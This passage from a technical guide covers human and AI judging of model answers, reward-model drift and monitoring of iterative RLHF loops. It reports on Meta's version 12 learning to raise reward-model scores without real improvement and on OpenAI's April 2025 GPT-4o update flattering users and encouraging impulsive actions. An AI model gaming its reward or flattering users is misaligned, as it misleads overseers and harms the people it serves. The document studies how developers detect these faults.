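A program can also reduce the number of judgments people make by not showing them hopeless candidates. In *Deep Interactive Evolution*, Bontrager, Lin and colleagues (2018) trained an image generator on a single kind of picture, such as shoes or faces, so most candidates look like a shoe or a face from the start. The generator turns 20 numbers into an image, and users evolve the numbers by selecting images they like.

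Sixteen volunteers tried to recreate a shoe and a face, spending at least ten generations on each. They rated their success at 3.8 out of 5 for shoes and 2.2 for faces. Many came close to their shoe within a few generations, while the faces were usually still improving near the end. But the generator had made the target shoe images, so it could certainly produce them, whereas the volunteers chose their own target faces, some of which it may not have been able to produce. The researchers did not run an ordinary IEC search for comparison, so the number of judgments this method saves is unknown.

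On Picbreeder, a website for evolving pictures, people publish pictures they have evolved and others evolve them further, so a long search can be divided into many short sessions. This reduces the work for each person but not the total number of choices. Earlier users' tastes also affect later searches, because later users start from pictures that somebody else chose to keep.

| Method | What it saves | Tested on | Error it can introduce |
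|---|---|---|---|
| Predict scores | User sees 20 designs out of 200 | Simulated users | Poor guesses when tastes differ |
| Score by similarity to a pick | 20 picks replace 200 judgments | Simulated users | Near-copies outrank better designs |
| Complete a partial ranking | Not measured in these accounts | Not stated in these accounts | Guesses the order of designs nobody compared |
| Restrict the search to a trained generator | Not measured | 16 volunteers | Leaves out what the generator can't make |
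| Share the search | Work per person, but not in total | A public website | Passes on earlier users' tastes |

### Why score predictors and reward models go out of date

A reward model does the same job for a language model as a score predictor does in IEC. Both learn from a limited number of human judgments and then score candidates that no person has seen. In iterative DPO, which Kim and colleagues use as a comparison method, a reward model replaces the raters completely. Each round, the language model writes pairs of answers to thousands of new requests, the reward model picks the better answer in each pair, and DPO trains the language model on those choices.

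Both kinds of model go out of date because the candidates change. For example, early answers may be so short that they leave out important facts, so raters rightly prefer longer ones, and the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. Several rounds later, every answer includes the facts and extra length only adds padding, but the reward model still favors it. This happens even if raters' preferences stay the same, because the original choices included no answers that were too long.

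Changing candidates may also partly explain why Wang and Takagi's predictors did better with recent scores than with all past scores, since recent designs are more like those the predictor has to score next. Another reason was that the scale shifted. A design that got a 1 late in the search could be better than one that got a 5 early on, so a predictor trained on both got contradictory examples.

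Reward models that learn from choices avoid most of the problem with scales, so there is less reason to discard old data than in IEC. Discarding it also leaves fewer choices to average, and the reward model may stop penalising an old fault that later comes back. A developer can test whether discarding helps by training one reward model on every choice and another on only the last three rounds, then comparing their predictions of 1,000 new human choices. If the two models disagree on 150 choices and the one trained on recent data is right on 90 of them, its lead is about two and a half standard errors.

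### How consistent AI judges are

An AI judge is a language model that compares or scores answers in place of a person. It doesn't tire, but it may not give the same verdict twice. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each with identical instructions. The most consistent model gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61% of 761 comparisons of chatbot conversations. By the earlier error formula, a person with 80% self-agreement would give the same answer all three times on about 70% of two-way choices. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the models could also call a tie.

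Running a model judge several times helps a little. On a test of whether summaries matched their source texts, the majority verdict of three runs was 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points more accurate than a single run. Turning off the randomness in the models' output made their verdicts repeatable but slightly less accurate.

An AI judge can be very consistent and still disagree with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 answers, and the correlation between pairs of raters averaged 0.97. The paper therefore argues that human inconsistency is unlikely to be the main reason its AI judges differed so much from the people.

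### AI judges that see an earlier verdict

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the instructions also described each text as a revision of an earlier attempt that had received a low score, which the researchers chose at random from scores below 4. Seven of the eight models then gave lower scores on average. GPT-4.1's fell by 0.41 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 0.71, while Llama-3.1-8B's barely changed.

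The effect may not come entirely from the number. The instructions also said which attempt this was, and in a closer test of GPT-4.1 on one text, the exact earlier score made almost no difference. The model may have been responding to being told that an earlier version had failed. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) changed only the number and found that the estimates of six small, older models mostly moved towards it, by widely varying amounts.

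Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 marketing messages that people had sorted into three categories. An older classifier had put 222 of them in the wrong category. GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of these mistakes when it wasn't shown the classifier's answer and 11% when it was. An AI judge that checks another model's answer should therefore give its own before it is shown the other.

Leaving out the earlier verdict is simpler than telling the judge to ignore it. That instruction prevented the average loss of accuracy on another set of messages but did not reduce the fall in scores on the text used to test it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made that fall larger.

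### Errors that more AI judges don't remove

AI judges can be consistently stricter than people. In *The Culture Within* (2026), people and two AI judges decided whether answers followed a documented cultural norm. The people approved 59% and the judges about 49%. When they disagreed, the judge was stricter about 86% of the time. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports a larger gap. When human experts thought an answer met a requirement, three AI judges agreed 22–49% of the time, compared with 89–98% when the experts thought it failed.

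A judge's strictness matters more in a comparison if it falls hardest on one style than if it applies equally to both answers. Such a bias is shared, so adding more AI votes may not remove it. *LLMAdBench* tested eight AI judges and found that five agreed especially closely, so their votes were not independent. The majority vote of all eight was less accurate than one small model trained on human preferences.

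A developer can correct the average error in AI judgments by having people judge a random sample of the same pairs. Suppose AI judges label 100,000 pairs and pick the warmer answer 60% of the time. If people then judge a random 1,000 of these pairs and pick the warmer answer six percentage points less often than the AI judges did on those pairs, the corrected estimate for the full set is 54%.

The number of human choices this saves depends on how often the AI labels match the human ones. If they differ on 20% of the sample, the corrected estimate is as precise as one based on about 1,260 human choices alone, so the 100,000 AI labels save about 260 human choices. If they differ on 5% of the sample and the average gap is three points, the AI labels save about 4,000.

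### Where people disagree with each other

AI judges agree with people less often on cases where people disagree with each other. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had three doctoral students and 13 language models classify texts from 14 political science studies. They compared each model with one student at a time, taking disagreement between the other two students as a sign that a text was difficult. In the seven studies where the students agreed most overall, the models matched the student on 89% of the texts the other two agreed on and 66% of the texts they disagreed on. In the other seven studies, the figures were 81% and 65%.

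The models also disagreed more with each other on the texts that divided the students. Nakamura and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts or instructions. After they clarified the instructions for one study, the students' agreement, corrected for chance, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also came closer to the students. But clearer instructions won't settle a real difference in taste, such as whether an answer about grief should mention faith, and a single AI verdict would hide that difference.

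Disagreement between AI judges can help a developer decide where to use people. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) compared three AI votes with the consensus of four people on pairs of grammar corrections. The AI label matched the human consensus 77% of the time when the AI vote was unanimous and 58% when it was split. Each group had at most 50 pairs, so the gap could partly be chance. People still need to check some of the unanimous cases, because the AI label differed from the human consensus in almost a quarter of them.

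An AI judge can be a reasonable substitute for people even when they often disagree with each other. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people agreed on which text was more persuasive only 56% of the time, but an AI judge matched the human majority 72% of the time. A majority is easier to match than one person, but the paper also compared the judge with one person at a time, using the remaining people as the standard. The judge did at least as well as the person in 84% of these comparisons.

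### Preserving the original mix of preferences

Preference Feature Preservation, the method from Kim and colleagues that keeps the original mix of favoured qualities, starts with 10,000 existing comparisons. For each one, GPT-4o infers which qualities probably decided the choice, picking one from each of five groups: style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness. The options for style, for example, are clarity, conciseness, format, vividness and consistency.

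A classifier then predicts which qualities suit each new request, and a further step changes these predictions as little as possible to restore the proportions in the original comparisons. For example, if clarity was the chosen style in 40% of those comparisons but the classifier predicts it for 60% of new requests, this step brings the share back to 40%. The system turns the resulting qualities into written instructions, and the language model writes two answers and selects the winner using its own learned preferences.

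The researchers ran four rounds with 5,000 new requests in each and no new human choices. The table compares the result with iterative DPO and with SPA, the self-labelling method theirs is based on. The win rates are corrected for length and come from AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares each model's answers with GPT-4's own.

| Training | Win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 7.6% | 901 |
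| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 13.1% | 1,709 |
| SPA, four rounds | 14.2% | 2,412 |
| Preference Feature Preservation, four rounds | 15.2% | 1,187 |

The lead in win rate is small, but the difference in length is large. The researchers also tested how often the models' preferences agreed with human labels. With the new method, agreement rose from 47% to 73% on harmlessness and from 63% to 81% on honesty, while both figures fell under the other two methods. The adjustment step seems to matter, since the win rate was only 12.5% without it.

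Preserving the original mix also preserves its faults, so if the first comparisons gave too much weight to a friendly tone, later rounds will too. The method tracks only 25 qualities and may miss a bias that isn't among them, and GPT-4o may misidentify the reason for a choice. Like mixing in reference data, the method can also hold back a change that raters would want. New human choices are still needed to tell whether the original preferences are worth keeping.

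### Spending 10,000 human choices

A practical rule is for the developer to decide how many choices the checks need and use the rest on new candidates. Each check must be large enough to detect the smallest change the developer needs to notice, because its precision depends on the number of choices it contains, not on its share of the budget. The split below illustrates one round, and its margins assume that many raters each make a few of the choices.

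| Use | Choices | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats with the answers swapped | 400 | Self-agreement to within 4 points, if it is near 80% |
| Probe pairs | 1,000 | Detection of a shift of about 4.5 points since the last round |
| Audit of pairs where AI judges agree | 800 | Their match with people to within 3 points, if it is near 77% |
| Audit of pairs where AI judges disagree | 800 | Their match with people to within 3.5 points, if it is near 58% |
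| New candidates | 7,000 | Training data for the reward model |

The developer could use 5,000 of the 7,000 training choices on pairs where the AI judges disagree or the reward model's scores are close. Human judgments help most on these pairs, but raters' small biases also have the most influence there. The other 2,000 choices should therefore go to pairs drawn at random from all the candidates, including some that the reward model scored poorly.

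One rater per new pair is usually enough. If raters make the same choice 80% of the time when shown a pair again, 7,000 single choices reveal a weak average preference about as well as 4,200 error-free choices would. With three raters per pair, the same 7,000 choices would cover only 2,333 pairs, and the majority choices would reveal the preference about as well as 2,000 error-free choices. Several raters per pair are more useful in an audit, where the developer needs to know whether people disagree with the AI judges or with each other.

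Unlike probe pairs, audited pairs can be added to the training data once the developer has calculated the audit results, with weights that correct for how the pairs were selected. This raises the number of human choices available for training to 8,600. Each new audit then needs pairs that neither the reward model nor the AI judges have been trained on.

The developer should use the audit results to decide how to divide the next round's judgments between people and AI. If people agree with unanimous AI judges on 90% of the audited pairs, and the disagreements show no consistent bias, the developer can leave more such pairs to AI. If agreement falls to 65%, people should judge more of them. If people can make 100,000 choices in total, the same checks would take only 3% of them. If they can make only 2,000, the developer could make each check a quarter of the size, which would use 750 choices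 and double the margins of error.

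## Monitoring a running loop and deciding when to stop

The checks described so far give a developer about a dozen numbers every round, which will sometimes conflict. Meta and OpenAI have each published an account of a release that looked good on some measures but turned out badly. In both cases, the misleading measures were closely related to the signals the company had trained on.

### Small steps before launch

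Before the public launch of Meta's chat-character model in July 2024, Nie and colleagues trained seven versions of it, mainly on paid annotators' choices. To compare a new version with the previous one, annotators chatted with a character and chose between the two versions' answers at each turn. The software picked one of the two answers at random to continue the chat, so that neither version could steer the conversation.

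People preferred the new version's answers only 50.2% to 52.5% of the time, while the reward model scored them higher 53.6% to 57.6% of the time. Human leads this small are hard to confirm individually. A 52.5% result needs about 1,600 choices to be two standard errors from an even split, and a 50.2% result needs about 250,000.

Comparing versions with the same opponent makes slow progress easier to see. Version 2 won 38.5% of human comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and version 7 won 46.2%. On the Luce scale, the five human-measured steps between those versions add up to about 0.26, which would raise 38.5% to roughly 45%. That is close to the measured 46.2%, so the small steps seem to have been real. The same calculation with the reward model's figures gives 71%, far above the human result.

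Part of that discrepancy is harmless. A reward model's win rate counts a tiny difference in score as a full win, while people often pick the slightly worse of two close answers. If the reward model had been right about every pair and raters had made mistakes on 20% of them, its average win rate of 56.3% would have dropped to 53.8% among people. The actual human average was 51.3%, so that error rate would explain about half of the gap. The raters may have made more errors than that, or the reward model may have overrated the new versions.

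A developer should therefore learn how large this gap usually is and watch for changes. At Meta it grew from 2.3 percentage points in version 2 to 7.2 in version 4, then shrank to 4.0 in version 7. Nie and colleagues report no human win rates for later versions, so readers can't track the gap after launch.

### Version 12

After launch, Meta tested each new version in a week-long A/B test, which randomly gave some users the new model and others the current one. The two main measures were engagement breadth, which is how regularly people used the characters, and engagement depth, which is how much the active users did. The table shows both, along with how often the reward model scored the new version's answers above the old version's. "Unclear" marks changes that could easily be due to chance.

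| Version | Reward-model win rate, user conversations | Reward-model win rate, internal conversations | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% (unclear) | +3.5% (unclear) |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% (unclear) |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% (unclear) | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
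| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% (unclear) | +5.0% |

Seven of the eight versions raised breadth and seven raised depth, but only six raised both. Version 12 was the clear failure. It had the highest win rate of any version on user conversations, but its win rate on conversations with internal testers fell below 50%.

Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Reinforcement learning had pushed the model towards answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, and the reward model scored such answers unreliably. The model had learned to earn higher scores on one kind of conversation without becoming more engaging. They concluded that reward-model win rates should stay below 65%, ideally around 60%, and that a large difference between the two win rates is a warning sign.

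The 65% limit is less convincing than the warning about divergence. Versions 10, 11, 12 and 14 each exceeded 65% on at least one kind of conversation, and three of those four clearly raised both engagement measures. The paper says that versions 13 to 15 kept to the new limits, but version 14 reached 68.1% and had the largest gain in breadth. The difference between the two win rates distinguishes version 12, the one failure, much better. It was 27 points for that version and no more than 11 for any other. With only one failure, it is unclear where between 11 and 27 points the danger begins.

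A high win rate is still a good reason to look more closely before release. Having people compare versions 11 and 12 might have exposed the problem without giving users in the test a week of worse service.

### How quickly the reward model went out of date

Meta's reward models lost much of their accuracy within a month. One trained on choices up to late September 2024 correctly predicted 72.5% of choices in the September batch but only 57.2% in the October batch. On choices annotators made during live chats with a character, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, about chance level.

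Retraining fixed most of this. Each time Nie and colleagues added a new batch, accuracy on logged conversations from that batch rose to at least 72%, with little loss on older ones. The December model still predicted 74.2% of the September choices. This is good evidence that the old and new choices were compatible, which weakens the case for discarding old data. The researchers credit their mostly stable annotation guidelines.

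A developer can routinely test the current reward model's accuracy on each new batch of human choices before training on it. A sudden drop in accuracy means the candidates, the raters or the task has changed. Fixed probe pairs can then help show whether the raters have changed.

However, the test choices need to be reliable. In a separate experiment, three annotators judged each pair. Training on one randomly selected label per pair barely raised the reward model's accuracy on other single labels, from 59.0% to 60.2%, because those labels were too noisy to reveal the improvement. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.0%, so single choices were good enough to train on.

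### Length, emojis and stock phrases

Nie and colleagues also tracked a changing list of stylistic features, such as an answer's length, its number of emojis, or whether it contained a phrase like "I feel like". They compared how common each feature was in chosen and rejected answers, and in the answers that rejection sampling kept and discarded. They measured the same features in the model's answers after each stage of training to find which stage had changed them.

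Answers did not keep getting longer in this loop. The average answer had about 52 tokens (words or pieces of words) in version 1, 68 in version 8 and 41 in version 14. Stock phrases were more of a problem. "OMG" appeared in about 4% of answers, and "LOL" and "mind blown" in about 3% each. A program removed such phrases from the training data and prompts, which reduced their use in live conversations by 60%.

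The paper describes a spike in emoji use around versions 11 and 12 that the team later corrected. But its table of results shows emojis in about 16% of those versions' answers, compared with 20% for version 10 and 28% for version 1. This discrepancy weakens the spike as an example of a loop that corrects itself.

In a controlled test, researchers hid all emojis from the reward model so that it could no longer reward them. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. The researchers concluded that the model was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. Correcting raters' choices or the reward model may therefore not remove a habit that also appears in the prompts.

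OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a verbal habit across several generations of models. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, a rate per answer nearly 80 times that of other answers. A reward signal meant to encourage that personality had favoured answers that mentioned such creatures in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

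The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, and developers reused some model-written answers containing it as training examples. GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, so it had the habit too. The source was a faulty reward signal, and the account doesn't attribute the habit to human raters. But a phrase that raters like could spread the same way, and the next model may already have learned it by the time a developer notices.

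Tracking many features produces false alarms. With 200 features and a warning level of two standard errors, about nine would cross the level by chance every round. At 3.5 standard errors, about one would cross it every ten rounds. Comparing each version only with the previous one can miss a slow rise, so the developer should also compare each version with the first.

### What rising engagement leaves out

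Meta's results are the best public evidence that people's choices can keep improving a model on its chosen measure over many rounds. Versions 13 and 14 still made large gains after a year of development. Because assignment was random, the differences within each test came from the versions, not from changes in the season or the app's popularity.

Some of those gains came from image features rather than better answers. Version 9 introduced images on request, and in a separate test this feature raised breadth by 1.7%, the same as version 9's entire gain. Nie and colleagues say the main driver of engagement in version 10 was images that the model offered without being asked. Other abilities moved in different directions between versions 8 and 14, with the score on a basic programming test falling from 70% to 56% and the score on a difficult mathematics test rising from 55% to 59%.

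The more basic limitation is that engagement is itself a choice by users, and it rises whether they return to a chatbot because it helps, because it flatters them, or because they find it hard to stop. A week-long test also can't show how people feel about their use after six months.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology of 981 people recruited to use ChatGPT daily. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely people may use ChatGPT more, so the study doesn't prove that heavier use caused harm, but it is a strong reason not to treat more use as proof of benefit.

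### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. These behaviours go beyond agreeing with false beliefs, but user approval can reward all of them.

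The GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

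A reward signal that seems safe at one weight can cause trouble at a slightly higher one. Suppose, for illustration, that the main signal scores an honest answer 0.3 above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If ratings make up 30% of the total reward, the honest answer leads by 0.06. At 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.02, and further training then favours flattery.

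The update generally did well in tests on fixed sets of prompts, and users in small A/B tests seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

The A/B tests were a poor safeguard against this fault. They measured users' ratings, choices between answers and use of ChatGPT, and the update had just trained the model on users' ratings. If people tend to reward flattery, they will do so in the test as well as in the training data. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users were more likely to come back to the new version daily, so it would probably have done well on an engagement measure like Meta's too.

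Some expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that, before the launch, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, managers put more weight on the favourable numbers.

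Users complained almost immediately. By Sunday 27 April the company had decided the model was behaving unacceptably, and that night it changed the hidden instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Rolling back did not completely solve the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it to preserve gains in mathematics, science and coding. A developer needs a record of how every old version scored on the fault, since the most recent one may already have a milder form of it. The developer also needs to remove the faulty version's ratings from the training data, or the next model could learn the same behaviour.

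### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good. It added sycophancy tests to its release process, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to let volunteers try some versions early.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that developers scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The A/B results are stronger evidence because they come from real conversations. But training on a sycophancy score can teach a model to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the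 score detects, so human testers should still look for other kinds.

OpenAI has since developed a check called Deployment Simulation. It takes recent conversations, removes the old model's answer and has the candidate model write a new one, so developers can count unwanted behaviour before release. After release, they can repeat the count on real conversations to check the forecast. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that for GPT-5.4, among behaviours whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast direction was correct 92% of the time.

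That would help with a sudden change like the one in April 2025, but less with slow ones. In the flattery example, flattering answers become only 1.05 times as common after the first round but about 1.8 times as common after 20, which is another reason to compare new models with much older ones.

Offline and live tests can still disagree. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on the August update, includes deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm. The share of answers that broke OpenAI's rules rose from 3.3% with the previous default model to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Live tests showed no increase, and OpenAI released the model and promised to investigate the difference.

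That may have been reasonable, since the simulated conversations don't represent ordinary use. But small live tests are poor at detecting rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 100,000 conversations would include about ten cases, and a rise to 15 would be only about one standard error. For rare and serious failures, a developer should not dismiss a clear decline on a harder test because a live test shows no problem.

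Outside auditors have even less information because, as OpenAI notes, they generally can't see real users' conversations for privacy reasons. The August report covers emotional reliance but has no section on sycophancy, so readers can't learn from it whether the April 2025 problem has stayed fixed. An auditor can instead ask the company for the same few measures for every version, including unreleased ones.

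### When to stop

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes stopping a single RLHF run when the model's score on an outside evaluation falls twice in a row, and keeping the best version so far. The evaluation has to be separate from the reward model, whose score can keep rising while the answers get worse.

In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, 60% of RLHF runs eventually went wrong in this way and the rest stayed healthy. The rule caught 99% of the bad runs and stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping at a fixed point caught all the bad runs but also stopped 64.5% of the healthy ones. Waiting for four declines almost never stopped a run. The researchers designed the simulated runs so that quality peaked and then fell, which suits their rule, and they did not test it on real training runs.

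The rule needs an adjustment for a loop that has stopped improving. If true quality is flat and each score contains independent random error, any three successive scores have a one in six chance of being in descending order. Over ten rounds, the chance of this happening at least once is about 77%. A developer can avoid most of these false alarms by also requiring the total fall to exceed two standard errors.

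A pause in progress is a weaker reason to stop. People preferred Meta's versions 3 and 4 to their predecessors only 50.4% and 50.2% of the time, so a developer who stopped after two flat rounds would have missed all the later gains. A developer following the two-decline rule would have continued, because the win rate against GPT-4o fell only once, in version 3.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found in simulations that retraining the reward model each round reduced overoptimisation, where scores rise without real improvement, but gains began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original model was the most robust, although it limited how far the model could improve. Meta's loop kept improving for longer, perhaps because it kept receiving new conversations and features. The number of rounds is therefore a poor stopping rule. A better rule is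 to stop when several rounds bring no measurable gain over a fixed opponent, or when raters can no longer tell which answers are better.

### A table for each round

The levels below assume 2,500 human comparisons of the new and old models, 1,000 probe judgments, 400 repeated pairs and 500 judgments of known-answer pairs. Levels marked "illustrative" are starting points that a developer should replace after a few rounds.

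| Measure | Warning level | Source of the level | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| All measures below | None has reached its level | Illustrative | Continue |
| Reward-model win rate over the previous version | Above 65%, with 60% as the target | Nie and colleagues | Have people compare the versions before release |
| Difference between win rates on user and internal conversations | Above 15 points | Illustrative, chosen after seeing Meta's results | Return to the earlier model and retrain the reward model |
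| Human win rate over the previous version | Below 48% | Illustrative | Return to the earlier model |
| Reward model's accuracy on new choices, before retraining | Below 55% | Illustrative | Retrain it on the new choices, then continue |
| Length, emojis or a stock phrase | Up by half since the first version | Illustrative | Clean the prompts and add outside data |
| Preference on probe pairs | Shift of 4.5 points | Illustrative | Find the cause, and refresh raters if exposure is likely |
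| Self-agreement | Down 6 points on pairs of similar difficulty | Illustrative | Shorten sessions or refresh raters |
| Accuracy on new known-answer pairs | Down 5 points | Illustrative | Give raters more time and tools, and stop if accuracy does not recover |
| Sycophancy | Clear rise over the first version | Illustrative | Return to a version without the rise and add outside data |
| Expert testers' concerns | Any serious concern that remains unexplained | Illustrative, based on OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative evidence | Delay the release |
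| Score on an outside evaluation | Two declines in a row | Zhang and colleagues, from simulations | Stop and restore the best version |

A single warning will often be a false alarm. If each of ten measures has a 2.5% chance of crossing its warning level by luck, at least one will do so in about 22% of rounds. The usual first step is therefore to repeat the measurement with new raters or new pairs while the current model stays in service. If users already have the new model and the possible harm is serious, the developer should restore the old one before investigating.

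Related warnings deserve more weight than isolated ones. Suppose the reward-model win rate is 67%, people prefer the new version only 50% of the time, and stock phrases appear twice as often as before. Together these suggest that the model has learned to raise its reward-model score through style, and more training on the same scores would probably make this worse. If the win rate is 67% but people prefer the new version 56% of the time, and nothing else has changed, the developer can reasonably continue.

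Before seeing a round's results, the developer should write down the levels that trigger action and the response to each, and name someone who can block a release. In April 2025, OpenAI had to weigh a vague concern from a few testers against favourable numbers from users when an update was already finished and ready to release. A rule agreed in advance would have required an explanation of the testers' concern before the launch.
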